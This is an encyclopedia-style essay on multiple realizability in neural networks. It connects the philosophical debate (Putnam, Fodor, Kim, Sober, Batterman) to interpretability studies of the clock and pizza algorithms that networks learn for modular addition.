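# Multiple realizability of learned functions in neural networks

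## What it means for two networks to do the same thing differently

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different kinds of mechanisms, called realizers, can carry out the same function. For example, a spring trap and a glue trap both catch mice. Philosophers developed the thesis in arguments about minds and brains. It now also comes up in the study of artificial neural networks, because two trained networks can reach the same answers by different internal mechanisms.

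### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. One task a network can learn is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 is 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do such sums on a clock with 59 hours. Each hour has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the network. The embeddings of the two hours go into a layer, which multiplies them by weights, sums the products and passes on the sums. Between layers, simple units apply a nonlinear function to the result. The most common type, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. Transformers, the family of networks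 behind today's language models, also have attention, a step that moves information between positions in the input, in proportions that depend on the input itself. The network's final outputs are the logits, one score for each candidate answer, and its prediction is the candidate with the highest score.

The weights start out random and are set by training, not by hand. The training procedure, called gradient descent, runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, over and over. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the result this way: "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." One consequence is that researchers typically do not know how their own models perform a task.

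Without regularization, the loss depends only on a network's outputs, so training can determine what the network does without determining how it does it. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers multiplies its input by 6 if the first weight is 2 and the second is 3. Weights of 1 and 6 give the same result, as do −12 and −½. All three networks have the same loss, but the number passed between the layers is different in each.

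Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in two-layer networks without ReLUs. Such a network turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the product. But the hidden representation W₁x, the list of numbers that the first layer produces, can change almost arbitrarily. In one demonstration, the task was to link items to their places in a hierarchy, and the researchers deliberately chose correct weights for which the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. Low error alone therefore doesn't rule out hidden representations whose shape is unrelated to the task, but extra requirements narrow the choice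 considerably. Among the solutions with the smallest weights overall, the pattern of similarities between hidden representations is always the same.

### Function, algorithm and mechanism

It helps to distinguish between function, algorithm and mechanism. Suppose two people sort a hand of playing cards. One picks up the cards one at a time and slides each into its place among those she already holds. The other lays all the cards on the table and repeatedly takes the lowest one left. Both end up with the same ordered hand whatever the deal, so they compute the same input-output function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs regardless of what happens in between. But they follow different algorithms, an algorithm being the sequence of steps and intermediate quantities that leads from input to output. Halfway through, she holds a sorted set of whichever cards she happened to pick up first,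 while he holds the lowest cards of the deal. Either algorithm could also run on a different mechanism, such as a sorting machine, in which different parts, with different activities and a different organization, together produce the behaviour.

The distinction goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). Marr used the example of a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the device does and why. The register adds because the rules that shoppers find fair for combining prices (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) define addition. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and which algorithm it applies to them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A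 child with a pencil may use the same algorithm that the register carries out with wires and transistors. Marr thought the levels were "coupled, but only loosely", with a wide choice open at each. He also noted that different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, so an outside observer may be able to tell them apart.

An older version of the scheme fits networks better. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, counted four levels because he separated the mechanisms that an algorithm uses from the hardware that implements them. In a trained network, the weights, units and connections make up the mechanism, and the chip it runs on is the hardware. Copying the weights to another brand of chip changes the hardware but not the network, and nobody in this debate cares about that kind of variety. Two networks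 that differ in mechanism differ in their weights, units and connections and in what these do.

Researchers make claims about networks at all of these levels, often without saying which. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from language models. A claim about function is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. A claim about its algorithm is that it first locates the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the verb to match. A claim about its mechanism is that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. A model could complete sentences grammatically with a different algorithm, or carry out the same algorithm with different neurons.

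*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recasts Marr's levels as maps from finer descriptions to coarser ones. In this account, many physical states correspond to one state of an algorithm, and many states of algorithms correspond to one function. Two networks that compute the same function may therefore run the same algorithm on differently arranged parts, or they may run different algorithms. A difference in algorithm is the more interesting discovery, but it is harder to establish.

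### Putnam's octopus

The thesis entered philosophy as an argument against the mind-brain identity theory of the 1950s, which held that a mental state such as pain is a kind of brain state, as water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam made the argument in *The nature of mental states*, a 1967 paper reprinted as Putnam (1975). He argued that the identity theorist must find one physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that no creature without pain could be in. Because the theory covers all mental states, it is false if even one of them, such as hunger, goes with one brain state in a mammal and another in an octopus. Putnam did not claim to have proved that this happens. He conceded that evolution had produced nearly identical eyes in the octopus and the mammal from different kinds of cells, and might conceivably have given both the same physical state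 for pain, but he thought it very unlikely that it had done so for every mental state. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which an organism is in by virtue of how its inputs, its other internal states and its outputs lead to one another.

This argument applies to more than pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines multiple realizability for any cognitive kind that has, or could have, more than one "relevantly different" physical realizer, and the thesis extends easily to functions outside psychology. Putnam's "functional state" includes the transitions between internal states as well as the input-output function, so two systems with the same functional organization in his sense already share something close to an algorithm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he later argued, in 1988, that one mental kind could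 also occur in systems in different computational states, and he then used this point against his own earlier theory. Networks that give the same answers using different algorithms are closer to this later case than to the octopus.

### Three claims that travel together

People who invoke multiple realizability often make several claims at once. The weakest is that one function *can* have many realizers, which is hard to deny and can be proved in particular cases. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two systems of four on-off units each. In one, every unit repeatedly resets itself according to whether an odd or even number of the other three are on, with some chance of error. In the other, the units form a chain, and each copies the one before it with a reliability of about 0.697. Two steps after the first unit is set, the first unit in the looped system holds a noisy copy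 of its own starting value, correct about 58% of the time, because the starting values of the other three units have entered the calculation twice and cancelled out. In the chain, the value has been copied twice by then, and the third unit holds it with exactly the same reliability. The two systems are indistinguishable from outside, but they differ on a measure of integration, which is roughly how far the parts of a system act as one whole. The looped system scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores zero.

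The two systems match only at a delay of two steps. On a scale where 0 means identical output probabilities and 1 means no overlap, they differ by as much as 0.477 at one step and 0.074 at three. Whether two systems "do the same thing" depends on which inputs and outputs one compares, so any claim that they do has to state them.

Whether trained networks actually differ in this way is a separate, empirical question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* treats multiple realizability as built into describing a system more coarsely, which is reasonable as a claim about what is possible. But a category that could include many kinds of member may turn out to have only one. Philosophers call the actual cases multiple *realization*, and these have proved surprisingly contestable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to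 the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could apparently still see. Sceptics replied that the function was not quite the same, because the animals saw much worse than normal ferrets, and that the realizers were not very different, because the auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. To count as a case of multiple realization, two networks would likewise have to compute the same function and do so in sufficiently different ways.

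*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that seem to do the same thing differently. Both take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, and both draw the same skull when run over all the pixels. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Plotting each hidden neuron's output across the pixels also gives a picture, and these pictures look radically different in the two networks. The evolved network comes close to a modular breakdown of the image, while in the other the information about a single feature is scattered in disconnected pieces. But only one of the two learned by gradient descent, so the pair is weak evidence about how much ordinary training varies from one run to the next. Networks trained on modular addition are better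 evidence. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the settings or the random start led networks with the same training data to qualitatively different algorithms, including one that adds angles on a circle ("clock") and one that works from the midpoint between two points on it ("pizza"). However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm.

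In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) argue that knowing how a function is realized can help us find out about the function, even if it has many possible realizers. They accept that a functional kind with many realizers is not identical to any one of them. But they reject the boldest claim drawn from this, that explanation belongs at the level of function and the study of mechanisms can be left to someone else. People can play chess with carved pieces or with coconuts in the sand, for example, because what makes something a pawn is how it may move. Someone who knows the rules can ignore the shape of the pieces. But an observer who has to work out the rules by watching should notice that the eight pieces in the front row look alike, because that is a good clue that they move alike. Anyone who studies a trained network is in the same position as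 this observer.

This seems right, but it only concerns how to discover things about one system. It doesn't show whether a discovery about one network will hold for another that behaves the same way.

### At which level do generalizations hold?

Whether findings about one network apply to another is a practical question for mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of trained networks. Researchers in the field look for features (meaningful quantities that a network represents), circuits (subsets of components that carry out a particular task) and learned algorithms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgment than on general laws. Suppose a team spends months learning how one network adds and on which inputs it is fragile, and someone else then trains another network to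 the same accuracy. Much of what the team learned should apply to the second network if sharing a function is enough for findings to carry over, but if the networks must also share a mechanism, researchers will have to analyze the second one to find out.

The question is whether reliable generalizations about networks concern what the networks compute or how they compute it. Philosophers of science have given four answers to questions of this kind, all in debates about minds, brains and the sciences that study them, so applying those answers to networks carries its own risks.

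Defenders of functional autonomy, led by Jerry Fodor, hold that the generalizations belong to the level of function, because diverse realizers may have nothing in common except their function. They also hold that one can state and confirm these generalizations without knowing the mechanism. Jaegwon Kim objected that a kind with truly diverse realizers is not projectible, meaning that finding a property in some of its members is no evidence that the others have it. He concluded that dependable generalizations hold only within each kind of mechanism. Others regard most of the diversity as trivial and expect that, once irrelevant differences are set aside, systems with the same function will mostly share a mechanism too. Some philosophers of mechanism deny that the two levels compete, because they consider a functional explanation to be a mechanism sketch, which is a mechanistic explanation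 with some parts and activities not yet filled in.

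## The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition

Testing these four views on networks requires at least two networks that give the same answers and whose inner workings are known in detail. The best-studied examples are the clock and pizza networks, which two teams analyzed in 2023. Whether they run different algorithms is disputed. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examines some of the original networks and concludes that both kinds use the same algorithm. The dispute is about the details of the two procedures, so this section goes through them step by step.

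### The clock: adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 possible pairs. For thousands of rounds it did well only on those pairs, and then its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100%, which researchers call grokking. The team then studied the trained network to find out how it added.

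The network's embeddings placed the hours around circles. On each circle, hour a sits at (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p, p is the number of hours, and k is a whole number called the frequency. When k = 1, the hours go round in their usual order. When k = 2, each hour sits two places past the previous one, so counting through all the hours takes two trips round the circle.

To add two hours, the network adds their angles. It has only the cosines and sines of these angles to work with, so it relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

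cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Every term on the right multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. Weighted sums alone can't do that. Attention can, because its proportions depend on the input. In the last step, each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

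This step is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on a or b, so the network can store them as weights. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens exactly when c is the right answer. Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues renamed it the clock.

One circle doesn't separate the candidates well, because a cosine is almost flat near its peak. With 113 hours, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.998. The network therefore used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. The right answer is at the peak on all five, but a wrong answer near the peak on one is usually far from it on some of the others.

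The evidence for this account is good. A weighted sum of the five cosine formulas explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with that sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while deleting everything except those five improved it. The team could also read off cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) from weighted sums of the ReLU units' outputs.

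### The pizza: averaging points

To see what happens when attention can't multiply, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with constant attention proportions, which added the embeddings of a and b before the ReLU layer. These networks still learned the task perfectly, and many still arranged the embeddings in circles.

Half the sum of two points is the midpoint between them. The sum-to-product identities give its coordinates:

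½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

Both lines contain the factor r = cos(w(a − b)/2). If t is the angle w(a + b)/2, the midpoint is r times the point on the circle at angle t. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and a midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two hours.

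The network can't use this midpoint directly, because the angle t is only half of the angle it needs and the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre when r is negative. Doubling t gives the needed angle and also removes the effect of the sign, since directions half a turn apart become a full turn apart, which makes them the same. The pizza algorithm is named after the pairs of opposite slices around the lines through the centre. Each pair corresponds to one answer, and the network has to determine which pair contains the midpoint.

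The exact formula for doubling an angle, cos 2t = cos²t − sin²t, needs multiplication again. But there is a good substitute:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. Absolute values are easy for a ReLU layer, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. So the network can take the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates and subtract one from the other, which gives |r|(|cos t| − |sin t|), or roughly |r| cos(w(a + b)). Doing the same with the axes turned by 45° gives roughly |r| sin(w(a + b)). The last step is the same as in the clock, and candidate c gets the score

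|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by |r|. Zhong and colleagues proved that any weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times a term that depends only on a + b, so the extra factor isn't specific to this method. They therefore identified the pizza by the pattern in its logits rather than by a particular arrangement of units, which meant that from the start different mechanisms could implement it.

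### An example with seven hours

In addition modulo 7 with a single circle (k = 1), w = 2π/7. Four pairs sum to 6, ignoring order: (3, 3), (2, 4), (1, 5) and (0, 6). The clock algorithm gives the answer 6 a score of 1 for all four pairs. The next-highest score is cos(2π/7), or about 0.623, for both 5 and 0, so the right answer leads by about 0.377. The pizza algorithm multiplies every score, and so the lead, by |r|.

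| Pair | Distance of midpoint from centre | Clock's lead | Ideal pizza's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1.000 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| (2, 4) | 0.623 | 0.377 | 0.235 |
| (1, 5) | 0.223 | 0.377 | 0.084 |
| (0, 6) | 0.901 | 0.377 | 0.339 |

Both algorithms get all four sums right, but with the pizza algorithm the correct answer has only a small lead for (1, 5), because 1 and 5 are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The pizza algorithm does well on (0, 6) because 0 and 6 are next to each other. These figures assume that it doubles the angle perfectly. If it uses |cos t| − |sin t| instead, the correct answer's lead for (3, 3) drops from 0.377 to 0.277, but 6 still scores highest.

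A single pizza cannot add antipodal pairs, which are exactly opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7, 2 is opposite 8 and 3 is opposite 9. These pairs have sums of 8, 10 and 12, but all three midpoints are at the centre of the circle, so the midpoint gives no information about the sum. If the number of hours is odd, no two hours are exactly opposite, but some are close. With 59 hours, |r| is only 0.027 for the worst pairs, so a small error elsewhere in the network could change the prediction.

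More circles also help the pizza algorithm. On a circle with k = 2, the seven hours are in a different order, so 1 and 5 are next to each other. If the network adds the scores from both circles, the pizza algorithm's lead for (1, 5) rises from 0.084 to 0.762. The weakest pair is now (2, 4), with a lead of 0.507.

### The evidence from networks with 59 hours

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail: Model A, with constant attention, and Model B, with ordinary attention. Both trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and got all the remaining pairs right. Model A uses the pizza algorithm and Model B uses the clock algorithm, although one sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section swaps the two.

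One of their measures, gradient symmetricity, is the average similarity between a logit's responses to small changes in each of the two embeddings. In a pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so changing a's embedding has the same effect as changing b's. In a clock, the network multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Model A's score is weaker evidence for the pizza than it looks, because constant attention passes on little besides the sum of the two embeddings, so the model was bound to score high whatever it did next. The score does show that Model A isn't a clock, which is also how Zhong and colleagues proposed to use it.

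Their other measure, distance irrelevance, tests for the factor |r| itself. It compares how much the logit of the correct answer varies among pairs of hours with the same difference a − b with how much it varies across all pairs. The measure is 0 if the difference fully determines the logit and close to 1 if the difference has no effect on it. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85, as expected for a pizza and a clock, and Zhong and colleagues treated this as the more decisive of the two measures. The cut-off is partly a matter of convention. They described typical pizzas as scoring below 0.4 and typical clocks above it, but used 0.6 when they sorted large numbers of networks.

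They also ran a more direct test called circle isolation, in which they kept one circle in the embeddings, deleted everything else, and measured the network's accuracy. With a single circle left, Model A answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as its weakness at near-opposite pairs would predict. With three circles it reached 91.4%. Model B's accuracy on a single circle didn't depend on a − b, and it reached 100% with three circles. After isolation, however, Model B's correct logits varied with a + b, which the clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the last step of the clock becomes inexact when only one circle is left, but they didn't test this.

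Isolation also made it possible to compare the logits with the two formulas. On each of Model A's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula explains so much because one formula is the other times |r|. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial logits made from the other. This follows mathematically, since the overlap is 8/π² when sums and differences are spread evenly. A formula that explains 80% of the variance in a network's logits may therefore still be the wrong one. The pizza formula is convincing for Model A because it leaves almost none of the variance unexplained.

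### How the ReLU layer doubles the angle

The subtraction |cos t| − |sin t| shows that a ReLU layer could double an angle, but trained networks do something messier. Zhong and colleagues examined a simple pizza network in which 44 units served a single circle, each with its own weights. The weighted sum of their outputs came very close to a cosine of twice the angle. They confirmed this by computing and plotting the sum, but that doesn't explain why those 44 sets of weights add up to a cosine.

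Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found a pattern in the weights that does explain it. Each unit has a preferred direction at some angle θ. Its output is proportional to how far the midpoint lies in that direction, or zero if the midpoint lies on the other side. The unit's outgoing weights raise the scores of the answers around the angle 2θ. In the main network Yip and colleagues studied, the outgoing angles were almost exactly double the incoming ones, and the preferred directions were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

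Adding up many such units is like estimating the area under a curve by cutting it into thin rectangles, with one rectangle for each unit. If there were infinitely many units, the sum would be an integral over all directions θ:

∫ ReLU(cos(t − θ)) · cos(wc − 2θ) dθ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the clock's score, up to a constant. The pizza's extra factor |r| is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which multiplies the whole integral. The earlier recipe is a rough version of this calculation. With only eight units, one every 45°, the sum reduces to exactly the recipe's two subtractions of absolute values.

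In the main network, which has a finite number of units, the rectangles missed the integral by only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also used the integral to bound the error without running the layer on every input. The bound was loose, at 48% to 70%, but it follows from the weights alone, which gives some assurance that the account isn't just a description fitted to the outputs. They then repeated the analysis on 151 networks that differed only in their random start and choice of training pairs. In 100 of these, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights had the same main frequency, as the account requires. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the circles. The account therefore fits most constant-attention networks of this design well.

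Yip and colleagues also compared the two formulas with the logits of the whole network, without isolating any circles. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula 86%, even though this network had constant attention and its units clearly behaved as the pizza algorithm predicts.

The reason is that most units also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. On a circle with doubled frequency, the two hours sit at the angles 2wa and 2wb, so their midpoint already lies along the angle w(a + b) and the network doesn't have to double anything. The distance factor on this circle is cos(w(a − b)). It equals −1 for two hours that are opposite each other on the original circle, and the network subtracts it, which adds

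−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the score of candidate c, up to a constant. For opposite hours this is a boost to the right answer, just where the pizza needs one. For two equal hours it takes something away, but there the pizza has plenty to spare. The overall effect is to even out the leads, and so the logits look more like a clock's.

Zhong and colleagues had already found circles with doubled frequency, which they called accompanying pizzas, and their formula for them has the same form as the one above. But they thought these circles contributed little, because Model A was still right 99.7% of the time without them. I think both findings can be true, since a component can change the logits considerably while rarely changing which one is highest. Zhong and colleagues also trained with much higher weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights throughout training, and they suspected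 that it had gradually pruned the accompanying circles.

### Hybrids and networks without circles

Some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained were not clearly clocks or pizzas. As they varied the setting between constant and ordinary attention, the measures changed gradually enough to suggest hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas.

A larger group of networks did not meet the criterion for circular embeddings. In some, the embeddings lay along a line, and in others along a looping curve in three dimensions. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly counted as circular, and the share was 12% or less with two, three or four layers. The criterion required the four main components of the embeddings to match pure waves almost perfectly, so some of the networks that failed it may still use circles for part of the computation.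 Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study, so their comparison of clocks and pizzas covers about a third of their successful one-layer networks. It is not known how many other algorithms the rest use.

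## The case for generalizations at the level of function

If findings hold only for networks that share the same inner workings, researchers may have to start again with each new algorithm. Defenders of functional autonomy think researchers can often avoid this, because the same laws can hold for systems with nothing physical in common.

### Fodor on money and physics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued against the view that all other sciences must in the end reduce to physics. To reduce a science is to derive its laws from physical laws, with the help of bridge laws that link the terms of the two sciences. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives an example from the kitchen. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles if they mix it with something sour. Bridge laws identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with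 carbon dioxide. Chemistry then explains why the first two produce the third. In general, a reduction has three parts:

S₁ → S₂ (the law of the special science)

S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂ (the bridge laws)

P₁ → P₂ (the law of physics)

Fodor doubted that economics works like this. According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good. If some coins contain less silver than others of the same face value, people spend the poor coins and hoard the good ones. To reduce this law to physics, someone would have to define monetary exchange in physical terms. But some exchanges involve strings of shell beads, some banknotes and some a signed cheque. Fodor accepted that every exchange is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, but he argued that a physical description of all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". And because laws also apply to cases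 that never happen, the list would have to include every form of money that people could invent.

Fodor also denied that such a list could take the place of P₁ in a law. For him, a kind is whatever figures in the laws of some science. Being less than three miles from the Eiffel Tower is a real property, but it appears in no law, so it doesn't define a kind. Fodor argued that even if each item on the list of exchanges has its own physical law leading to some item on a second list, it doesn't follow that there is a law leading from the first list to the second. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction produces heat. It is true, but hardly a law, that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat.

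Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, saw no reason why a law couldn't contain a list of different realizers. The law that water boils above 100 °C is also a kind of list, since it covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. Sober granted that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas the realizers of a special-science kind work in different ways, but he didn't see why this difference should matter. He also thought that deriving Gresham's law from a list of physical laws would make it less mysterious, however many times the word "or" appeared. He may be right about both, but a bare list is of little use for prediction because it gives no indication of what to expect from an item that isn't on it yet.

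The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a generalization that is lost at the lower level. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what he saw, what he knows about emergency numbers and what he intends can predict that he will dial another 1. A physiologist could trace the nerve signals and muscle contractions in this one case, but that account would not cover the countless other physical ways in which people can learn the number, notice an emergency and press a key.

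Fodor held that neither the truth of such a generalization nor the strength of the evidence for it depends on whether the realizers have anything physical in common. This is the claim of autonomy. An economist can test Gresham's law against trading records without knowing any physics. Lower-level explanations are still needed, however, because the laws of special sciences have exceptions. If someone wants to stand up but fails to because of a cramp, the explanation is physiological. Fodor thought the real purpose of reduction was to explain how physical mechanisms make events conform to the higher-level laws, and he expected the same mechanisms to explain why some events don't.

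Fodor presented all this as a bet about how the world is, not a proof, and computers were part of his reason for making it. He thought progress in computer simulation could refute reductionism, because if a machine without neurons could share an organism's psychology, no neurological kind could match the psychological one. Kim later objected that kinds with such varied realizers don't support induction. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer, 2009) takes its title from a question Fodor asked in response to Kim.

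### Putnam's square peg

Putnam's argument concerns explanations of single events. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is that the peg and board are rigid, and the peg is narrower than the square hole but its diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is too long for the round one. With enough computing power, someone might also deduce the result from the positions and forces of all the particles in the peg and board. Putnam thought this deduction would be either no explanation or a terrible one. Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* reports his argument that an explanation must bring out the relevant features of a situation, which this deduction would bury in irrelevant information. The geometrical explanation also covers a brass peg of the same size,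 even though its particles are quite different.

Lugg replied that the deduction might still be an explanation, just not a revealing one. Sober made a similar point by comparing the peg's particles with its colour. The peg would still have gone through only the square hole if it had been another colour or had consisted of different particles in the same shape. But the particles produce this result, while the colour has no effect on it. So something can be part of the explanation even if it could have been different without changing the outcome.

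Sober concluded that the geometrical explanation has breadth and the one about particles has depth. Scientists want both, and he considered the preference for one over the other "a matter of taste". He thought that unity counts when scientists decide which of two competing theories to believe, but both accounts in Putnam's example are true, so they don't compete.

Sober is right that a general explanation isn't automatically better than a detailed one. But the choice usually depends on what someone wants to know, so "taste" makes it sound more arbitrary than it is. For example, someone needs the peg's geometry to work out whether a brass copy would fit, but needs to know that the peg is made of wood to work out whether it will still fit after a week in the rain.

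### Why unlike systems behave alike

Details alone may not explain why different systems behave in the same way. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, uses rainbows as an example. The sizes and shapes of the raindrops may explain the pattern of colours in a particular rainbow, but the pattern is always the same even though raindrops vary from one shower to the next. Batterman argues that explaining every individual rainbow would not explain why they are all alike. Physicists use the term "universality" when systems behave in the same way despite differences in their details.

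His main example is the behaviour of fluids near their critical point, the temperature and pressure above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. For water the critical temperature is about 647 kelvin and for carbon dioxide about 304. Below it, the liquid is denser than the vapour, and the difference shrinks to nothing as the fluid warms up. Close to the critical point, it shrinks according to the rule

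difference in density ∝ (distance from the critical temperature)^β

where β is about one third for both fluids. At an eighth of the distance, the difference in density is therefore about half as large. More surprisingly, the magnetization of a magnet disappears according to the same rule, with the same β, as the magnet approaches its own critical temperature. In a model of a flat, two-dimensional magnet, however, β is one eighth.

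The explanation comes from a method called the renormalization group. Physicists model a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows, each pointing up or down. They divide the grid into blocks of nine arrows, replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the nine did, and work out how strongly the new arrows influence one another. Then they shrink the new grid to the old spacing and repeat. Each round removes some detail. At their critical points, many different systems converge on the same description, which further rounds leave unchanged, and these systems share the same β. Its value depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the ordered state, but not on most of what distinguishes iron from nickel or a magnet from a fluid.

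Batterman describes an objection by Alexander Reutlinger and Marc Lange, who argue that these systems' shared dimensions and symmetry are enough to explain why they behave alike. He replies that this doesn't explain why those features matter and the others don't. An explanation of universality has to show both that the behaviour is stable when the details change and why it depends on the few features the systems share.

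Batterman's work would fill a gap in Fodor's account. Fodor later wondered how stable regularities can arise from a jumble of microscopic interactions, and *Why is there Universal Macro Behavior* treats Batterman's work as an answer.

A comparable explanation for networks would have to show that some behaviour stays the same when the random starting weights, the number of units or the algorithm changes, and explain why. Pointing out that the networks all learned the same task wouldn't be enough. The integral that Yip and colleagues found provides such an explanation on a small scale, since it shows why many different sets of weights can carry out the pizza algorithm. But it doesn't explain why the clock and pizza algorithms would have anything in common beyond their answers.

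### The argument for networks

Fodor was writing about minds and markets. If one applies his argument to trained networks, a step he did not take himself, it goes like this:

1. Some reliable generalizations hold for all networks that compute a given function, whatever their mechanisms.
2. These mechanisms have nothing relevant in common except the function, so a description of them all would be an open-ended list.
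3. Such a list is not a kind that figures in laws. A law about clocks and a law about pizzas do not add up to a law about clocks-or-pizzas.
4. Researchers who describe only mechanisms will therefore miss these generalizations. Researchers who describe functions can state them, and can confirm them without looking inside any network.

Putnam's peg adds that a mechanism-level explanation, even where one is available, would include details that make no difference.

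The first premise is the hardest to establish for networks. Fodor could point to existing generalizations in economics and psychology. A generalization about networks has to do more than restate the task. For example, every network that adds correctly on a clock with 59 hours gives 2 for 30 + 31, but this is part of what it means to add correctly. A useful generalization would predict something that wasn't used to pick out the networks, such as how many training examples they need, which errors they make when noise is added to their weights, or how they change with further training.

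Generalizations of this kind are easy to find when they concern a network's effects on its surroundings. When a spam filter blocks messages that contain certain words, spammers start misspelling those words. They do this whether the filter is a neural network or a list of rules, because they only deal with its decisions. Gresham's law is similar, since it describes what people do with money. Interpretability researchers, however, mostly want to know about the network itself, and function is a less reliable guide to that. For example, the generalization that networks that add correctly are least secure on nearly opposite hours holds for plain pizzas but not for clocks.

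The second premise is also open to doubt. Shell beads and cheques have little in common physically, but clock and pizza networks both place the hours on circles and use the same last step. If the other networks are equally similar, the list of mechanisms won't be wildly disjunctive, and researchers may be able to state the shared generalizations in terms of algorithms.

Sober's discussion of probabilities raises a further difficulty. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer through either of two ingredients, each found in different cigarettes, and one is more dangerous than the other. The probability that a smoker gets cancer is then an average of the two risks, weighted by how common each ingredient is, so it changes if manufacturers switch ingredients. Sober therefore doubted that such a probability expresses a law, if laws must stay the same over time.

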